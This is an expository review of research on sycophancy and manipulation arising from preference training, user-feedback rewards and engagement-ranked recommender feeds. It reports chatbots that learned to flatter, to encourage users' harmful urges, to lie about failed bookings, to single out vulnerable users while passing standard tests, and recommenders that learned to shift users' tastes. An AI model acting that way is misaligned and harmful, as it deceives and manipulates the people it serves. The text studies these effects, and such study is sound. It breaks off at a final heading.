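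Researchers can measure how much preference training contributes to sycophancy in open models, because their developers publish a copy from each stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three model families on three kinds of sycophancy: dropping correct answers, echoing opinions and protecting a user's self-image. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in several others. Tülu 3, for example, abandoned correct answers under pressure in 50.9 per cent of cases before preference training and 45.1 per cent after it.

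The effect of training on agreement depends largely on which behaviour a test measures. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 model versions from five families. Models that had only gone through pre-training already tended to favour an answer that the question attributed to the user or a professor, but they mostly kept an answer when the user merely objected to it. Models began giving way to bare objections in post-training, as early as the stage in which developers fine-tune them on example conversations. Preference training then reduced this tendency in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. Yao and colleagues think much of the disagreement among earlier studies arose because some measured whether models favour an attributed answer and others measured whether they give way to an objection.

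Preference training can also increase agreement without any biased rater. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that the rate at which OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers rose from 12 to 32 per cent during this training. OLMo's developers had used direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In about half of the pairs, a large model had written the preferred answer and a small model the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give way to users. None of the pairs showed a chatbot giving way, but training on them still made OLMo 3 more likely to do so. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected labels on the pairs written by the large and small models, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent.

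This fits the covariance formula, since training rewarded whatever set the large model's answers apart, even a tendency that no single answer showed. It does not fit the idea that the bias must start with raters. The open models are also limited as evidence about human ratings, because the preferences used for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came from a judging language model or from a rule that the larger model's answer is better. Even when preference training barely changes such models, training on people's approval might have changed them. Some of the example conversations used earlier in training may also have been written by chatbots that had learned from ratings, which would make ratings an indirect cause.

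### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In the muscle example λ is 0.5 at every β. Agreeing answers then earn 0.5, the same as corrections, and agreement stays at 30 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more than the starting model, this one stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. Training can still favour the better-written corrections over the worse ones. But the penalty only prevents an increase, and the original 30 per cent remains.

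The penalty also lowers approval somewhat. At β = 4, ordinary training would bring the average reward in the example to 0.88 on the raters' scale, compared with 0.65 for the penalised model. A company that judges its chatbot by ratings would consider the penalised model worse.

Detection is the larger difficulty, because the developer needs a program that recognises what the user believes, whether the belief is false and whether the answer endorses it. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse it by leaving out the evidence against it. Training against a flawed detector may teach the chatbot to agree in ways that the detector misses. A separate penalty for each question would take too much computing, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one penalty for all questions with false beliefs, which will be too strong for some and too weak for others. They did not train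 a model with this penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a similar signal.

Editing the reward model directly has given uneven results. *One Bias After Another* describes an attempt to remove the internal pattern that separates agreement from disagreement. After the edit, a small Skywork model switched to the user's wrong answer 30.2 per cent of the time on one set of questions, down from 54.5 per cent. On a set of mathematics questions, a model from the Allen Institute for AI switched more often after the edit, with its rate rising from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent.

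A developer could instead replace raters with a language model that grades answers by written rules, which Shapira and colleagues suggest as a way to avoid human bias. But the rules can reintroduce the bias, depending on which values they stress. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with rules that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, and compared it with models whose rules played these values down. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher under the supportive rules. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect. When they picked values at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it.

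## Training chatbots on the reactions of their users

Unlike paid raters, whose instructions a developer can rewrite if it dislikes the results, chatbot users react without instructions. They press a heart because a reply cheered them up, ask for a different reply because the first one bored them, or put the phone away. Companies already log these reactions, so turning them into reward takes little extra work. An engineer labels each logged reply as a success or a failure according to what the user did next, then trains a reward model to predict the label from the conversation. The company can use the model's scores to pick which reply to send, to train the chatbot or to decide which new version to release.

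### Chai and the length of conversations

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used these conversations to make its chatbot more engaging. The researchers started from GPT-J, a freely available language model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels and other literature, because fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland.

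Chai labelled its chatbot's replies according to users' behaviour, so nobody had to rate them. A reply counted as a success if the user kept writing afterwards, and the last reply or two before the user left counted as failures. The app also has a button that requests a different reply, and any reply that a user replaced this way counted as a failure. The company collected 50 million partial conversations with these labels and used them to train small reward models, most with 124 million parameters. Chai used the models' scores to choose the best of four candidate replies at each turn, a method called best-of-N selection, and did not train the chatbot itself on the scores.

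In the main test, Chai gave separate groups of new users the same chatbot with different reward models for thirty days. The figures below show the change relative to that chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
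| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most increased retention after a month the least. The retention figures have an error of about 4.5 points either way, which is small enough to show that retention did not rise with conversation length. A company that wants regular users would therefore choose a different label from one that wants long sessions, although both count as engagement. The percentages are relative, so if 10 users in 100 had come back without a reward model, 13 would have come back with the best one.

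In shorter tests, which usually ran for twelve hours, each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 points to the gain in conversation length, with no sign of levelling off at 24 million examples. Making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points. This is what we would expect from the argument's first premise if the training signal is free and plentiful.

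Explicit ratings were less useful. The app asks for a star rating on 5 per cent of replies, and users gave the top mark of four stars to 84 per cent of the replies they rated. Because the ratings varied so little, a reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2 per cent, within the margin of error. Models that learned to avoid the lowest ratings lengthened them by about 9 to 10 per cent.

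The reported sizes of these effects call for caution. The abstract links a 70 per cent rise in conversation length to the 30 per cent rise in retention, but in the thirty-day test the version that raised retention by 30 per cent lengthened conversations by only 16.8 per cent. The preprint also has an "X" in several places where a result should be. Conversation length depends on more than what the chatbot writes, since adding a one-second delay to each reply shortened conversations by 3 per cent. Most importantly, Irvine and colleagues did not examine what the selected replies contained, what users came to believe or whether the extra hours benefited them.

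### Meta and the heart button

Han and colleagues went further than Chai and trained the chatbot's own parameters on user reactions. They made three copies of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three were rewarded for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, as judged by reward models that Meta had fitted to the choices of trained annotators. The copies differed only in the weight given to another reward model, which predicted hearts. That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users of its live chatbot to the three copies.

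Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with the smaller weight and by 28 per cent with the larger one. Hearts are rare, so the larger gain was from 1,000 to about 1,280 per million replies. The replies hardly changed in length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth is much of what people want.

Alongside this gain, helpfulness scores fell by 4 per cent with the smaller weight and 16 per cent with the larger. Safety scores also fell in both copies, though the paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained. Part of the conflict with safety arises because users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request, so the reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with little success, and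 relied on the safety reward to counteract them.

The two copies trained for hearts also learned to exploit the link between hearts and farewells. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72 per cent of replies from the first copy, 2.0 per cent from the second and 2.8 per cent from the third. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the third copy said goodbye in every reply. The second and third copies each asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first.

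Chai's labels would have penalised this behaviour, because a farewell ends the conversation. The effect of user feedback on a chatbot's personality therefore depends largely on which reaction the company counts. The repeated farewells were unusually easy to detect, because counting a word was enough. Han and colleagues checked the change in tone with a sentiment classifier and by reading examples, and they concede that these methods can miss subtler changes in behaviour.

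### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two public explanations, called the withdrawn update overly flattering or agreeable. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the more serious faults of validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

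OpenAI first said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, and its second explanation described the training in more detail. The company combines several reward signals, for such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

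The two accounts don't make it entirely clear what was new. In the first, OpenAI wrote as if thumbs data were already part of its ordinary training, so the change may have been to use them as a separate reward. OpenAI didn't identify the primary signal, and neither post reports a test of the same update without the thumbs data. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment. Meta's experiment makes the diagnosis plausible, since helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose, but the GPT-4o case alone isn't enough to separate the effect of the clicks from the effects of the other changes.

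OpenAI had run several kinds of test before the release:

- Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality gave generally good results.
- Safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, which is a different problem from flattering well-meaning ones.
- Expert testers talked with the model, and some reported that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not flag sycophancy as such.
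- A trial with a small share of users compared thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the users seemed to like the new version.

None of these tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The user trial was very unlikely to catch it, because a model trained to please users will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether users are pleased. OpenAI went with the trial results despite its testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

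*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation republished by the Khaleej Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They write that the company then tried these on users, and a version known internally as HH stood out. Some parts of this account are better supported than others.

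| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023 | Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, by name |
| The rate of daily or weekly return was an important measure by April 2025 | No source given |
| Users preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it daily | Four unnamed employees |
| The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off | One unnamed member of that team; OpenAI's second post describes similar doubts |
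| Training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked | No source given; OpenAI's posts broadly agree |

OpenAI's posts mention "usage patterns" but not daily return, so that detail depends on the four employees' accounts. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, confirmed that OpenAI pays attention to whether users return, which it regards as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. If the four employees are right, an engagement signal helped OpenAI choose the update, even if it wasn't used as a reward in training. The procedure resembles best-of-N selection, but applied to whole models instead of replies. Choosing once from a few models exerts little optimisation pressure, but the pressure can build if a company repeats the choice with each release. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year.

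The public reaction partly supports the view that people learn to rate flattery lower. It seems that users quickly rejected absurd flattery but a milder form survived. Complaints about the update began at once. One user mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI began to withdraw the update within three days. But it restored a version from late March that Hill and Valentino-DeVries also consider sycophantic, based on a post in which Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. They report that OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

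OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat faults such as deception or a poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and said it would give more weight to the judgement of expert testers. In the first post, it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when it used feedback. It did not promise in either post to stop training on users' reactions.

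Measuring users' reactions over a longer period might not have caught the problem. HH reportedly did well on daily return, which takes longer to observe than a thumbs-up. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study suggests that frequent use is poor evidence of benefit, though it doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may turn to chatbots more.

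### Training on users who reward harm

It would be unethical to let a chatbot practise on people with addictions to find out how bad this training might become, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to play the users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already gone through safety training, and trained it in rounds.

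1. The chatbot replies to people in a range of invented situations.
2. A second language model takes the user's part and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations stand in for those that received a thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth for those that received a thumbs-down.
4. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.
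5. The updated chatbot starts the next round.

KTO suits this kind of data because it needs only separate good and bad examples, not the paired answers that RLHF normally uses. The researchers repeated the rounds until the ratings stopped rising. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations across four settings, so the chatbot could not succeed by memorising them.

| Setting | Situation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
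|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user feels drawn to something harmful, such as gambling, theft or violence | Support for the urge | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking assistance | A booking fails, and the user can't see the error | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | A good experience after taking the risk | To omit the dangers so that the user goes ahead |
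| Political questions | The question reveals the user's opinions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme, even though the original model behaved well in almost every case. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering taking medicines from work to sell, and the trained chatbot called the plan clever. KTO can reinforce only what the chatbot produces, so a behaviour that is rare at the start gives training little to amplify. Repeated rounds can still make it common, because each round starts from the model that the last one produced. In the earlier example about muscle and fat, ten rounds of ideal training at β = 1 would raise agreement from 1 per cent to 60 per cent.

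The settings differ in how much persuasion they involve. In therapy talk and political questions, the user already leaned one way and the chatbot only had to agree. In action advice, the user was undecided, and the chatbot learned to steer the user towards the option that would bring better ratings later in the conversation. This greatly increased the share of simulated users who took the risky action. The false booking confirmations gave users a new belief. In both of these settings, training on approval led the chatbot to influence what users believed or did, because that influence earned approval.

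Most real people would presumably object to a therapist who encouraged their gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Most now gave sensible feedback, but a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful urges. The chatbot received notes on each user's background, which described the minority as gullible or overdependent and the others as independent. Even when the minority was only 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

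Feedback from the other 98 per cent of users did not stop the chatbot from targeting the vulnerable ones. A reward model fitted to ratings from strangers has to average their tastes, but a chatbot that can tell users apart gets the most reward by treating each kind differently. The cue need not relate to gullibility. When half of the users were vulnerable and only a favourite colour, red or blue, distinguished the two groups, the chatbot learned to target the vulnerable users faster than it had with the notes about character. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful. In another version, both groups started with identical messages, and the chatbot had to infer the difference during the conversation. It targeted users less accurately, giving harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with the vulnerable group and 20 per cent of those with the others.

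Standard tests revealed little of this. The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original on the sycophancy tests of Sharma and colleagues and on a test of toxic language. When only 2 per cent of users were in the vulnerable group, the differences vanished. A company that adopts sycophancy tests, as OpenAI promised to do, could easily still overlook a chatbot that flatters only certain people.

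Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. The researchers first added examples from publicly available safety datasets to each round of training. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly. But scores on the standard tests improved, so this remedy could make a harmful chatbot look safer.

They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, screen out harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of the screen, including a scale from 1 to 5 and a set of written principles, and none was clearly best. In therapy conversations and political questions, the screen removed most of the bad examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful habits from the borderline ones that passed. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to discourage people from booking,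 for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The screening model was shown that the booking had failed and told that hiding an error was deceptive, but it still let many of these replies through.

The researchers also asked the trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it wrote that a man three days off methamphetamine needed a small dose to keep his job. This reasoning can't show whether the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model produces its answer, and the prompt pressed the chatbot very hard to explain its motives. But a developer who reads the reasoning may find a well-meaning explanation for harmful advice.

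### How much simulated users can show

No real users took part, which is the obvious objection. The researchers chose the prompts that determined what the simulated users liked, and some of the situations were artificial: the booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took risky actions had a good time. A language model that rates replies is also more consistent than a crowd of real users, and it may have odd preferences that a trained chatbot can exploit.

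Williams and colleagues reply that they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, which requires only a small minority of users to give feedback of this kind. They say real people might do so because they want validation, because they give it before the harm appears, or because they wish to corrupt the chatbot. The booking setting depends least on assumptions about users' character, since even a sceptical customer can't mark down a hidden error.

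A greater difference between the experiment and practice is how often people react. In each round, one conversation in eight served as a positive or negative example. Meta's users react far less often. If a vulnerable 2 per cent of them reacted as often as everyone else, they would have supplied only about 2,000 of the 100,000 hearts in Meta's training data. The simulations don't show whether that is enough for a chatbot to learn to treat this group differently, especially when other rewards discourage it.

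Model size matters less. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. When they tried to optimise over conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable, and harm did not rise significantly above the level reached with one or two turns. Delayed feedback therefore made manipulation harder to learn too, at least with this method. The advantage that the main argument attributes to social skills seems to apply mainly to influence that gets quick results.

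Tests on real users provide only partial evidence. Meta's trial found that the chatbot became more cheerful and said goodbye too often. But Han and colleagues broke down their results by topic, and an average over everyone who asks for relationship support would not reveal a chatbot that misled a few of them. Williams and colleagues also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take very harmful actions came from companies, including Chai, that publicly report optimising for user feedback. They suggest that engagement training could explain what Chai's chatbot wrote in one such case, which ended in a man's suicide. This is a conjecture, since a chatbot fine-tuned on novels could plausibly produce the same text without any reward model.

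### How Claude's users rated disempowering conversations

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* offers evidence on whether people reward replies that may harm them. The researchers analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, using a tool that summarises them without showing the researchers the users' messages. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs become less accurate, their value judgements stop being their own, or their actions stop matching their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or does afterwards, so the study mostly measured the potential for these effects.

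Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort the user's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In other conversations, it declared a user's partner "toxic", or wrote complete romantic messages and advised how many hours to wait before sending them. A few users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, and wrote that "it wasn't me".

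The researchers also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. This held for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. A company that used these ratings as reward without any correction would favour such conversations. The finding supports Williams and colleagues' assumption that some real people approve of replies that could harm them, but it doesn't show that training on the ratings made Claude worse.

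The higher ratings may have other causes. The risky conversations were concentrated in subjects such as relationships, lifestyle and health. Advice on these subjects may earn more approval than computer code simply because users can't run it to see whether it fails. The users who rate conversations are also a small, self-selected group.

*Who's in Charge?* also reports a test of a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model fitted to preferences. Although its developers had explicitly trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, in tests on artificial prompts it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers think a change in who gives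 feedback, or growing trust in AI, might equally explain it.

The ratings could reflect a flaw in short-term feedback or a lasting human wish to defer to somebody else. A person who asks for a finished message and gets one has some reason to be satisfied. Asking the same people again a week later would help to separate these explanations, but would also bring back the delay and expense that companies avoid by using free reactions.

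## What recommender systems show about influence

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products a person sees. Companies trained them on clicks and watch time years before chatbots had buttons for liking a response, and researchers have since surveyed people who spent weeks on different versions of the same feed. These surveys provide some of the best evidence on whether ranking by engagement changes what users think.

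### How platforms rank a feed

A large platform has too many items to score them all on every visit, so programs called candidate generators first cut millions of items down to a short list. A ranking model then predicts how likely the user is to click on, comment on or share each item, and how long they will watch it. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results for each item and puts the items with the highest totals at the top. It records what the user does next and retrains its models on these records.

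The choice of weights can reverse the order of a feed. Suppose a calm post has a 10 per cent chance of a click and a 1 per cent chance of a comment, while an angry post has a 6 per cent chance of a click and a 3 per cent chance of a comment. If clicks and comments count equally, the calm post leads by 11 points to 9. If a comment counts five times as much as a click, the angry post leads by 21 to 15. Facebook made a change of this kind in 2018, when it began to favour "meaningful social interactions" by giving more weight to posts likely to start conversations. People also comment to quarrel, so a weight meant to encourage friendly conversation can also reward provocation.

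*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a candidate generator that YouTube trained by reinforcement learning. A suggested video gets no reward if the user doesn't click on it. If the user does click, the video also gets credit for their activity over the next 4 to 10 hours, so training can favour a video that leads to more viewing later in the day. YouTube retrained the system continuously on data less than a day old. The system learned from real viewers because Chen and colleagues considered it unworkable to simulate them realistically.

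Records of past behaviour are biased training data because a platform sees reactions only to the items it showed. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten imaginary videos, worth 1 to 10 points, and an old system that showed the lower-value videos more often. A new system that learns directly from the old one's records recommends each video in proportion to its worth multiplied by how often the old system showed it. The best video then gets less than 5 per cent of the recommendations, and the two in the middle get about 14 per cent each. If reactions count more heavily when the old system rarely showed the video and the new one would show it often, the new system learns to recommend the best video most often.

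On YouTube itself, the correction nearly tripled the share of suggestions that fell outside the earlier model's most-suggested videos. Viewing time did not clearly change, but people watched 0.53 per cent more videos. A further correction, which accounted for YouTube suggesting several videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85 per cent. Each improvement became the baseline for the next test, so the gains cannot simply be added together, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions. Chen and colleagues took the rise in videos watched as a sign of greater enjoyment, but they report results only for viewing, and people can watch more without enjoying it more.

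Engineers are still developing this approach. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also describes training on records of earlier sessions, and *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) applies reinforcement learning to whether users come back.

### What a higher click rate can mean

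Suppose a man who repairs bicycles begins to click on more of the videos a platform suggests. The platform may have found more repair videos. It may also have changed what he likes, if months of racing clips have made him a fan of the sport, or what he believes, if a clip has convinced him that helmets are useless. Only the change of belief is persuasion in the usual sense, and it might not affect his clicks.

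The average click rate can also rise when no user has changed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news outlet whose inflammatory stories attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. The resulting audience clicks more, and a platform that looks only at the average could easily mistake the increase for better recommendations or a change in its readers' tastes.

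Theoretical work on recommenders tends to blur the difference between tastes and beliefs. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. This is reasonable in a model of clicks, but many people enjoy conspiracy videos they don't believe. Simulations of clicking therefore show at most how a recommender might change tastes, and evidence about beliefs has to come from asking people.

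### Why a recommender might gain by changing its users

A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. The second is an example of what Krueger and colleagues call auto-induced distributional shift, which is any change that a system causes in its own later inputs. Such shifts can be harmless or even useful, as when a collision alarm reduces collisions. In a feed, however, the system could earn a better score by changing people's interests instead of serving them.

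What a recommender learns depends on how far ahead its reward extends. A myopic recommender is trained only on the next click, so it gets no reward for a change that increases clicks later. If the reward covers a whole session or month, the recommender may learn to make recommendations that get fewer clicks now but lead to more later.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated this with political articles. One of their users clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones, and the recommender has thirty articles to show. Articles from the opposing side make the simulated users keener on their own side, an assumption the researchers based on studies of social media. For a simple calculation, assume that each right-wing article adds 5 percentage points to the user's chance of clicking on later left-wing articles, up to the limit of 75 per cent that Kasirzadeh and Evans set.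 The expected numbers of clicks are

only left-wing articles: 30 × 0.40 = 12

seven right-wing articles, then 23 left-wing ones: 7 × 0.10 + 23 × 0.75 ≈ 18

A recommender that maximises clicks over the session would thus open with seven articles that the user mostly ignores, because they make the user more partisan. The first right-wing article loses 0.3 of a click and adds 0.05 of a click to each left-wing article that follows, so it increases total clicks only if more than six follow. If each right-wing article added only 0.01, a session of thirty articles would be too short to recover the loss.

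In the simulation, the recommender learned this strategy for every kind of user except centrists. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their tastes and the second quarter showing mainly right-wing articles, then got more clicks because their views had grown stronger. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They test for it by asking whether the same training would have produced different recommendations if articles had no effect on what users like later. They deliberately used a learning method guaranteed to find the best strategy for a problem this small. A commercial system has no such guarantee and would have to learn from noisy records that a click on the twentieth article was partly due to the fifth. Williams and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they tried to train chatbots over longer conversations.

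In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. The researchers compared a myopic recommender, trained for immediate engagement, with one trained for long-term engagement. To measure what users might lose, they also scored the chosen items by the tastes users had at the start and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

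| Recommender | Engagement | Score by starting tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender gained the most engagement and pushed almost everyone towards the same tastes. Its users ended up with items that had no value by their original tastes. The myopic recommender moved tastes in the same direction but less far, so a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it. The penalty largely prevented the shift but cut the long-run recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent, which few companies would give up willingly.

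A company may also reward such shifts unintentionally. In a simulation, Krueger and colleagues trained 20 news recommenders, each of which learned only to predict the current click. After every ten steps, an outer procedure replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. Readers' interests changed faster and further than under ordinary training, because recommenders that had made their readers more predictable scored better and were kept. OpenAI reportedly chose among versions of GPT-4o in a similar way, though with far fewer rounds. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the recommenders among separate groups of readers, so that none could benefit from its own past influence. This worked in their simplest tests but not in the news simulation.

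All three simulations share the weakness that their designers built in users whose tastes a feed can shift. Carroll and colleagues set theirs up so that manipulating users would raise a long-run recommender's score, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice. The simulations show that ordinary training can teach a recommender to exploit such an opportunity, but only experiments on real people can show how large the opportunity is.

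### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

Ranking by engagement does not reliably give people what they say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm selected with those users would have seen in a feed that showed the newest posts first. The algorithm showed more emotional posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences instead reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with, which is a milder form of flattery.

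That audit recorded how users felt about particular posts, and those feelings may not last. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to look for lasting effects during the 2020 US election. They moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Related experiments in the same collaboration reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources. These did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded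 that altering feed algorithms has limited power to reduce polarisation.

A narrower change to the feed did have an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues asked volunteers on X (formerly Twitter) to install a browser extension. For a week, the extension moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy up or down in their feeds. This changed the volunteers' affective polarisation, or how hostile they felt towards the opposing party. The experiment shows that the order of posts can affect these feelings, but because the researchers chose which posts to move, it does not show that a system trained on clicks would choose the same order.

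Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking without the company's involvement. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 1,206 of them had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off. Changes in the table are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean more engagement or more conservative views.

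| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| View that investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Party loyalty and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

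All the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of turning it off were. The attitude changes were modest but not trivial. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who didn't switch. The plausible range for the combined effect on attitudes was 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations, and the effect seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

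Gauthier and colleagues also recorded what the two feeds contained. Posts in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes on average, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11 per cent of posts in the algorithmic feed and political activists 27 per cent, compared with 27 and 22 per cent in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 15 per cent of the chronological feed. The difference was smaller for liberal posts, at 33 and 32 per cent.

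### Why the results differ

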